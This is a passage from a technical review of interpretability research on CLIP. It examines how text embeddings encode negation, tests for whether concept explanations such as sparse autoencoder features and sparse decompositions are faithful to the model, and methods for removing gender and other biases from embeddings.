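CLIP's actual picture rankings show the same thing. The rankings for "a X" and "no X" had a correlation of 0.94. For the query "no X", a picture that contained the object outranked one that lacked it 88.8% of the time, compared with 88% for "a X". So "no X" finds pictures of X about as well as "a X" does.

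The outcome changes when CLIP chooses between the texts "X" and "not X" for one picture, because the cosine with "X" cancels and only the effect of "not" remains. At a scale factor of 100, the averages in the table give odds of 5.5 to 1 for "X" when the picture contains it, and 2.2 to 1 for "not X" when it doesn't. CLIP can therefore choose the right text for a picture even when the same embeddings lead it to choose the wrong picture for a text. Individual pictures vary widely around these averages, so the real advantage is small. When Alshehri and colleagues had CLIP choose between captions such as "bicycle" and "no bicycle", it was right 58% of the time.

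They also enlarged the part of the negated embedding that doesn't point along "X". The AUC for ranking pictures rose from 12% to about 66%, which confirms that the signal was present but too weak. The same change failed for "neither A nor B" because the remaining part tended to rank pictures with the objects above those without them, with an AUC of 17%.

### Steering along the negation direction

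If the signal is merely weak, strengthening it inside the encoder should improve retrieval. Sammani and colleagues took the direction $d$ that their probe had learned at each layer, scaled it to length one and mixed it into the end token's vector $h$:

$$h\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,d$$

Steering was tested on 25,000 pictures with 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. Vision-language models judged whether each retrieved picture lacked the object the query excluded and matched the rest of it. According to the largest judge, steering raised the share of correct top results from 44.9% to 54.3%. CLIP retrained on NegBench's captions reached 53.1% with that judge, but scored slightly higher than steering with two smaller judges.

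The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.13, and larger values made the results worse. On a second test with unusual scenes, steering raised the share of correct top results from 60% to 80%, but the test had only ten queries.

The improvement suggests that the direction affects how CLIP handles negation, although steering along a random direction would be a useful control. It is also surprising because a shared direction can't encode which object to avoid. Steering at every layer may explain this, since later layers can combine the stronger negation marker with the object's name. Adding one fixed vector to the finished embeddings would not allow this.

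### Subtracting the denied concept

*SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) argues instead that no single vector can represent "not a cat", because the phrase fits dogs, apples and countless other things. Its proof is meant to show that no vector can score all other pictures higher than cat pictures by a fixed margin. But the steps show only that cat pictures would need negative scores. The vector opposite to "cat" gives them negative scores, so this proof, like the one by Kang and colleagues about ideal spaces, leaves a possibility open.

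Their method represents "A but not N" as a region close to "A" and outside the neighbourhood of "N". To score pictures, however, it uses the region's central direction, which is again a single vector:

$$\hat d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)\,e_a-\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)\,e_n}{\sin\theta}$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_n$ are the embeddings of the affirmed and denied parts, $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $\alpha$ is now the angle that sets the size of the neighbourhoods. If $e_a$ and $e_n$ have a cosine of 0.8 and the neighbourhoods extend to a cosine of 0.9, $\hat d$ is about $1.16\,e_a-0.21\,e_n$, so the method subtracts some of the denied concept.

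This works well on NegBench's multiple-choice questions. For MSCOCO questions whose correct caption only denies something, CLIP's accuracy rose from 6.6% to 71.8%. In the retrieval task, the right picture was among the top five for 55.1% of queries, up from 47.9%. This gain is weaker evidence because CLIP reaches 54.8% with the original captions, so deleting the denial would do almost as well.

Alshehri and colleagues score each concept separately and apply the logic outside CLIP. For a single denied object, their corrected score simplifies to

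$$s=v^\top t_{\text{not }X}-2\,(v^\top t_X-\mu)$$

where $\mu=0.22$ is roughly the cosine that separates pictures with an object from pictures without it. In the earlier example, the picture with $X$ falls to 0.173 and the one without it rises to 0.258, which reverses the ranking. Accuracy at choosing between an affirmation and its denial rose from 58% to 88%, and ordinary retrieval hardly changed. Setting $\mu$ to 0.18 instead removed the gain.

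They conclude that the fault lies in the similarity score rather than in the embeddings. For a single negation, that conclusion is too strong. Apart from a constant, their formula is the ordinary dot product of the picture's embedding with $t_{\text{not }X}-2t_X$. If the text encoder produced a vector in that direction, CLIP's usual score would rank the pictures correctly. Their argument is stronger for "A and B", because the score should then depend on whichever object matches less well, and a weighted sum can't do that.

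*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) presents the newest of these methods. A small text model finds the denied phrase, and CLIP scores the denied object and the rest of the caption separately. With a CLIP model trained on LAION data, accuracy on the MSCOCO questions rose from 24.8% to 82.4%. The best version compares the objects named in all the answer options, so a caption's score depends on the other options. It also relies on evidence that an object is present, which can't show whether a denial such as "a skier not looking at the camera" is true.

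All three methods identify the denied object from the caption's words. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, instead train a module to predict the denied object's embedding from CLIP's text vectors, then subtract that embedding's similarity to the picture. This is a better test of whether the encoder records what the negation applies to. Accuracy was 96.6% on new captions from the training dataset, but only 34.5% on NegBench's MSCOCO questions. The module seems able to recover the denied object from the encoder's vectors when the sentence pattern is familiar, but it generalises poorly. It also uses vectors from the first three layers, so its successes don't show that the finished embedding is enough to identify the denied object.

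### Retraining on negated captions

Alhamoud and colleagues attribute CLIP's difficulty with negation to its training data, which contains few negations. They generated tens of millions of captions containing negations and retrained CLIP on them. As a control, they retrained CLIP on the same pictures with their original captions.

| Training captions | Ordinary retrieval, top five | Negated retrieval, top five | Multiple choice |
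|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| With denials added | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| With denials and multiple-choice training | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

About two thirds of the best gain in negated retrieval also appears in the control, so that share comes from further training rather than from the denials. The multiple-choice gains do depend on negation. Training directly on multiple-choice questions gives the highest score but loses the improvement in ordinary retrieval.

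Results from Sammani and colleagues' judge suggest the same problem with retrieval scores. On NegBench, the original CLIP's top picture matched the rest of the query 47.2% of the time, and 40.3% of the time it also lacked the denied object. So about 85% of the matching pictures lacked the denied object, perhaps because most pictures lack any given object. After retraining on NegBench's captions, this share was 88%.

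Ranking pictures for "no X" is a stricter test than choosing between captions. Alhamoud and colleagues' retrained CLIP ranked a picture without the object first only 12.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the original. The best of five retrained models reached 19.0%. Retraining can teach a model to choose between captions without teaching it to prefer pictures that lack the object.

#### Chest X-rays

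Radiology reports often state that something is absent, so errors with negation matter more there. They also make it easier to test negation separately from absence, because doctors can describe many absences without a negation. In *NAST*, Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026) paired phrases such as "no pneumonia" with affirmative equivalents such as "aerated lungs". All seven medical models they tested did worse with the negated wording, so part of the difficulty comes from the wording rather than from seeing absence in a picture.

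In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) retrained the text encoder but not the image encoder of CheXagent, a chest X-ray model. Ordinary contrastive training improved retrieval for negated prompts by about 10%. Adding the opposite prompt and an image of the opposite condition to each example raised the gain to nearly 15%. Both versions did slightly worse on affirmative prompts. The share of the score attributed to the negating word rose from 0.107 to 0.127, and plots showed clearer separation between affirmative and negated prompts.

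The gains show that changing the text side alone can help. But the study used only 230 training images, 70 test images and one condition, effusion (fluid around the lungs). The encoder could have learned "no effusion" as a fixed label for healthy-looking images. Testing the retrained model on "no pneumonia" would show whether it had learned anything more general about "no".

### Which claims survive

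A probe can detect "not" in CLIP's text embeddings, and on average the word moves the embedding of a single object in a useful direction. But "no" barely changes the ranking of pictures, so CLIP searches almost as if the word were absent. CLIP does worse on "neither A nor B", where even the part of the embedding that the two object names don't account for favours pictures containing those objects. Nobody has shown that a single vector can't express a simple negation, and subtracting the object's embedding is a workable way to build such a vector.

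An analyst can mistake a concept list for a list of what the caption asserts. "Dog" will probably rank highly in an explanation of "a garden with no dogs", but this shows only that the caption mentions dogs. Comparing the caption with "a garden with dogs" and "a garden" helps to separate the effect of the negation from the effect of mentioning dogs.

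## Checking whether a concept explanation is true of the model

A list of concepts can sound plausible and still be wrong about what a text embedding does in CLIP. An analyst can check the list with five tests, ordered roughly from least to most effort. If an explanation fails an early test, the later ones aren't worth running.

| Test | Procedure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Replace the embedding with the explanation and classify again | CLIP and the explanation choose different classes |
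| Sufficiency | Keep only the concepts that the reader will see | The full list reproduces CLIP's answer, but the displayed part doesn't |
| Stability | Change the vocabulary, the template or the random seed | The words change although the embedding and the fit don't |
| Controls | Repeat the procedure with random words, shuffled labels or an untrained encoder | The control scores about as well |
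| Intervention | Weaken or remove a concept in the embedding | CLIP's answers stay the same, or unrelated answers change |

### Why an exact split doesn't settle the names

Some methods split a score into contributions that add up to it exactly, which can be mistaken for proof that the explanation is right. Suppose a picture activates "striped" at 0.6 and "indoors" at 0.2, and a text activates them at 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying the two activations for each concept gives contributions of 0.30 and 0.02, which add up to 0.32, so "striped" seems to account for 94% of the score.

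Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by $\sqrt2$.

| | First axis | Second axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, original axes | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Text, original axes | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| Contribution | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Picture, rotated axes | 0.57 | 0.28 | |
| Text, rotated axes | 0.42 | 0.28 | |
| Contribution | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

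The total stays the same, but the first axis now accounts for 75% of it. That axis points halfway between "striped" and "indoors". If an analyst kept the old names, the explanation would be wrong even though its numbers still added up to the total.

The same freedom exists with thousands of concepts. EZPC's score is $v^\top AA^\top t$, and for any rotation $R$,

$$(AR)(AR)^\top=ARR^\top A^\top=AA^\top$$

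Replacing $A$ with $AR$ changes the concepts' contributions but none of the class scores, so the loss for imitating CLIP is the same for both matrices. Only the loss that keeps the columns near their phrases differs between them, and a higher λ weakens its influence.

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) use this freedom in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*. Their method, CEDAR, learns an invertible change of axes that concentrates the information in each embedding on a few coordinates. *ConceptBasis* describes the change as a rotation, after which each axis is named after the nearest text concept. Sparsity is a reason to prefer one set of axes to another, but the axes that give the sparsest description may not correspond to any words, so the names have to be tested separately.

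### Agreement and sufficiency

A concept explanation has to choose the same class as CLIP for each picture. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because if each classifies 60% of pictures correctly, they may both be right on as few as 20%. When they choose different classes, as EZPC and CLIP sometimes do, the explanation doesn't explain CLIP's prediction. A high cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt embeddings can't replace this check, since Bhalla and colleagues often got similar cosines when they used random vectors instead of words.

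With a single caption, the analyst can't check whether the original and rebuilt embeddings predict the same class, but can rank a fixed set of pictures by their cosine similarity to each embedding and compare the two rankings.

Sufficiency is a stricter requirement, because readers see only the top of the list. Suppose CLIP prefers "tiger" to "leopard" by a margin of 0.03, and the contributions of 450 words add up to that margin. If the ten displayed words contribute only 0.01, they explain a third of it. At a scale factor of 100, those ten words alone would still favor "tiger", but at odds of 2.7 to 1 instead of CLIP's 20 to 1.

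### Changing the vocabulary or the model

Sparse sums are sensitive to correlated words, which may explain part of the turnover in PromptSpLiCE's lists. A learned dictionary's directions are fixed before they are named, but the names still depend on the list of candidate words.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) studied an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on a layer of CLIP's image encoder. A program labeled each feature with the best-matching entry from a word list, and the researchers counted how many entries were used at least once. The labels included 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, 55% of a list of 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet, and 28% of a list of 20,000 common English words.

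Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder fails to represent many concepts. That may be true, but each feature can take only one name, so a word can go unused because a near-synonym matched slightly better. The figures are better evidence that the concepts a dictionary appears to contain depend on the word list used to name its features. An analyst can test a particular name by naming the feature from two separate lists and checking whether the two names mean the same thing.

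Changing the model can invalidate the dictionary. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and applied it again after ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP. The unexplained variance rose from 22% to 128%, which is worse than predicting a vector of zeros, and only 19% of the features carried over.

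Morelli and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty that kept the embeddings close to the originals. Unexplained variance stayed at 23%, but the feature overlap was still only 67%. They interpreted this as the model changing which features it uses. Some of the change may come from the autoencoder's rule of keeping only the strongest features, since a small shift in an embedding can change which of two nearly equal features is kept. Shifting the embeddings by the same distance in random directions would help measure how much of the change comes from this rule.

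### Random descriptions as a control

Before 2023, several methods improved CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by having GPT-3 describe each class. One of them, DCLIP, compares a picture with texts such as "waffle, which has a round shape" and averages the cosine similarities. The individual similarities look like an explanation in which the round shape is one reason for choosing "waffle".

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32.

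| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.6% |
| One random set of GPT-3 descriptions, used for every class | 58.2% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| Descriptions of the class with their words shuffled | 57.6% |
| Descriptions of another class | 55.0% |

Random text raised accuracy as much as real descriptions did. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over varied wordings, which makes the text embedding of the class name more robust. DCLIP's improvement over plain CLIP is therefore not evidence that CLIP recognised waffles by their shape.

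They also replaced the average over descriptions with the single best-matching description. Average accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below CLIP without descriptions. If CLIP were using the details in the descriptions, the best match should have raised accuracy.

The last row of the table is close to a shuffled-label control, because it keeps the descriptions but attaches them to the wrong classes. The drop below plain CLIP shows that the content of the descriptions affects the predictions. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy falling from 43.3% to 33.6% on satellite images but staying at 52.5% on bird species. For birds, an explanation that listed the wrong species' features would have passed the accuracy test equally well.

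Two sets of text can also give similar accuracy while affecting CLIP's predictions differently. On food photographs, random text was slightly more accurate than GPT-3's descriptions (83.3% against 82.8%), but the descriptions changed considerably more of CLIP's individual predictions. Broad categories were more useful than details. Adding a word such as "food" or "breed" before the class name raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 59.0%, partly by clarifying ambiguous names such as "boxer".

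A later reply, *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024), found that it does if the right descriptions are selected. The descriptions it selected using feedback from CLIP's embedding space still distinguished the classes in tests that didn't average them with class names, so averaging over class-name prompts can't fully explain the benefit. But selecting descriptions this way favours phrases that work for CLIP, whether or not they describe the pictures correctly.

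#### Untrained encoders and shuffled labels

Comparing CLIP with an untrained encoder tests whether a result depends on what CLIP learned. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of concept hierarchies, this comparison showed that the order among text embeddings came from training, while much of the order among image embeddings did not.

Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can score without any real pattern to learn. A bag-of-words baseline then shows how much of the score above that level could come from the words alone.

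### Removing gender through sparse features

An intervention tests whether a named concept affects the model's output. The largest experiments of this kind come from debiasing research, which tries to remove information such as gender from embeddings while preserving the rest.

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) used CLIP's image embeddings of celebrity portraits to compare several ways of finding gender features among the 16,384 features in their autoencoder. One method ranked features by how closely their activity followed a picture's cosine similarity with texts such as "a photo of a male". This method, which is much like naming a feature after its best-matching text, failed to find the relevant features. Comparing each feature's activity on pictures of men and women worked better.

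Setting the features found by that comparison to zero cut a measure of gender imbalance in search results from 0.114 to 0.061. But it also lowered the AUROC for hair colour in the worst group from 0.755 to 0.528, barely better than guessing (0.5). Some of that drop may come from rebuilding the embedding with the autoencoder. Rebuilding it with all features intact would test this. A different edit removed one direction built from the encoder's weights, with an adjustment to protect information about hair colour. It reduced the imbalance to 0.079 and kept the AUROC at 0.752.

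In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited text vectors inside the CLIP encoders of image generators. For each profession, they subtracted the average features of women's biographies from the average features of men's. They then weakened the resulting direction in the vector for the word naming the profession in the prompt.

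They generated ten images for each of 83 professions and measured the average share of the more frequent gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share fell only from 85.2% to 83.5%. A generator that chose men and women with equal probability would average about 62%, because ten random choices rarely split evenly. In SDXL, the share fell by more than six points, but a standard score for image quality and variety dropped from 13.8 to 10.3. Although the direction had a sound origin, removing it left most of the bias in place. The edit may have been too weak, or the generators may get gender cues from elsewhere. Because the edit acts on an inner layer at one word, the experiment provides little evidence about the finished text embedding.

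### Sparse Embedding Modulation

Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, edited the finished text embeddings and left both CLIP encoders unchanged. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 16,384 features on 8.5 million captions, then gave each feature $j$ two scores between 0 and 1:

- The content score $C_j$ is the share of 328 neutral sentences that activate the feature less than the query does.
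- The bias score $B_j$ is high if the feature responds more strongly to prompts about one gender than to neutral sentences and to prompts about the other gender.

Write $h_j$ for the feature's activation and $n_j$ for its median activation on the neutral sentences. The new activation is

$$h'_j=M_jh_j+(1-M_j)\,n_j,\qquad M_j=(1+C_j-B_j)^2$$

For the query "a photo of a doctor", a "male" feature might have $C=0.5$, $B=1$, an activation of 0.4 and a neutral median of zero, so $M$ is 0.25 and the activation falls to 0.1. A "stethoscope" feature with the same activation but $C=1$ and $B=0.2$ has an $M$ of 3.24, so its activation rises to 1.3. SEM therefore strengthens content features as well as weakening biased ones. A simpler version needs no list of biases. It uses $M_j=C_j^2$, with several paraphrases of the query to make the content score more reliable.

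The table shows results for the larger of the two main CLIP models. "Worst group" is the accuracy for the combination of class and bias attribute that CLIP is least accurate on. Waterbirds is an image dataset in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird.

| | Original CLIP | Bias named | Bias not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, all pictures | 86.9% | 85.6% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair, worst group | 78.0% | 82.4% | 74.4% |
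| Waterbirds, all pictures | 86.2% | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 39.6% | 63.1% | 52.3% |

Naming the bias helped the worst groups with little loss of overall accuracy. Without the name, the edit helped with classifying birds but made hair colour classification worse for all groups. In searches for queries such as "a photo of a criminal", naming the bias lowered the gender imbalance from 0.114 to 0.097 on one collection of faces but raised it from 0.040 to 0.047 on another.

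The edit also left much of the gender information in place. For 100 professions, it raised the average cosine between texts such as "a photo of a female doctor" and their male counterparts from 0.956 to 0.974, which reduced the distance between them by roughly a quarter, from about 0.30 to 0.23. It preserved the profession fairly well, with a cosine of 0.878 to the original neutral text, compared with only 0.415 after projecting the gender direction out of the whole embedding.

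#### Separating the effects of the edit

The full edit doesn't isolate the effect of the bias features because it also boosts content, so Guimard and colleagues tested a version that only weakens the bias features. For blond hair, worst-group accuracy still improved over the original CLIP in both models, as expected if the "gender" label is correct. For Waterbirds, the smaller model's worst-group accuracy fell from 25.0% with the original CLIP to 8.1%. The "background" features in that model evidently also carried information about the birds.

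Another comparison left out the autoencoder and took the median of the paraphrases' embeddings. With the smaller model, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 56.3%, higher than the 49.8% from the version that doesn't name the bias. The median barely helped the larger model, which reached 40.0%, so the larger model's gain did depend on the autoencoder's features. Interventions therefore need averaging over wordings as a control, as class descriptions do.

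*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra et al., 2026) tested the version without named biases on new datasets. It raised worst-group accuracy from 37.6% to 88.4% for judging age in portraits, but lowered it from 74.7% to 66.2% on pictures of actions that usually happen in particular places. The place may be real evidence for the action, and a method that weakens everything outside the query's core meaning will weaken that evidence too.

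### Correct names and overlapping directions

Mertia and colleagues also tested whether failures come from naming the wrong bias. Their vehicle pictures had two misleading clues, the background and an accompanying object. A linear classifier on CLIP's original image embeddings reached 38.7% accuracy in the worst group. PRISM, a method that removes biases proposed by a language model, lowered this to 3.2%. With correct descriptions of both clues, PRISM reached 17.7%, still well below the 38.7% without debiasing.

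The text directions for the two clues had a cosine of 0.58, so removing one deletes about a third of the other's squared length. Mertia and colleagues think the classifier then relies on what remains of the other. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Wring Out the Bias* that projecting out one bias can amplify others that nobody considered.

Some overlap comes from how researchers estimate the directions. The usual method takes the average embedding of pictures with a concept and subtracts the average embedding of pictures without it. If most striped things in the data are animals, the "striped" direction will include some "animal". *ConceptBasis* instead fits all 256 of its concepts in one regression, so each direction reflects the difference a concept makes when the others stay fixed. On the same adapted embeddings, the regression lowered the typical cosine between directions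 from 0.171 to 0.111.

After further training to separate the concepts, the typical cosine between concept directions was 0.057, but the directions detected their concepts slightly less well than simple averages did (an AUROC of 0.868 against 0.907). Averages can use "animal" as a clue to "striped", so a direction that detects a concept very well can still be a poor tool for changing that concept alone.

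Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether each of the 65,536 features in their image autoencoder produced the concept it was named after. They activated one feature at a time while a vision-language model described a blank white picture in one word, then compared that word with the feature's name. Only 18.8% of the features scored above average on both the fit of the name and the effect, close to the 17.0% expected if the two scores were unrelated. How well a name fit a feature therefore barely predicted whether the feature would produce the named concept.

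### Whether people find the concepts correct or useful

Few of these studies asked people to judge the explanations. Moayeri and colleagues did, but their crowd workers judged only whether single-word labels were relevant, and the labels described vision models' class vectors, not texts.

Most researchers use another model to judge explanations. *ConceptBasis* took its concept labels from the language model Gemma 4, and Wu and colleagues had a vision-language model decide whether a generated person looked male or female. Kulkarni and colleagues named features with a tool that relies on a vision-language model. Such judges can score tens of thousands of features, but they can share CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP and the judge both associate lawns with dogs, the judge will not flag "lawn" as a wrong name for a dog feature.

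Correctness and usefulness also need different questions. To measure correctness, people can look at the texts that most activate a feature and pick its name from a list that includes names of other features. To measure usefulness, they can read the explanation of a text and predict which of two pictures CLIP will match with it. A second group should do the same with an explanation of a different text. If both groups predict equally well, the explanation isn't useful, even if it sounds sensible. The bird descriptions that Roth and colleagues swapped without losing accuracy might well fail this test.
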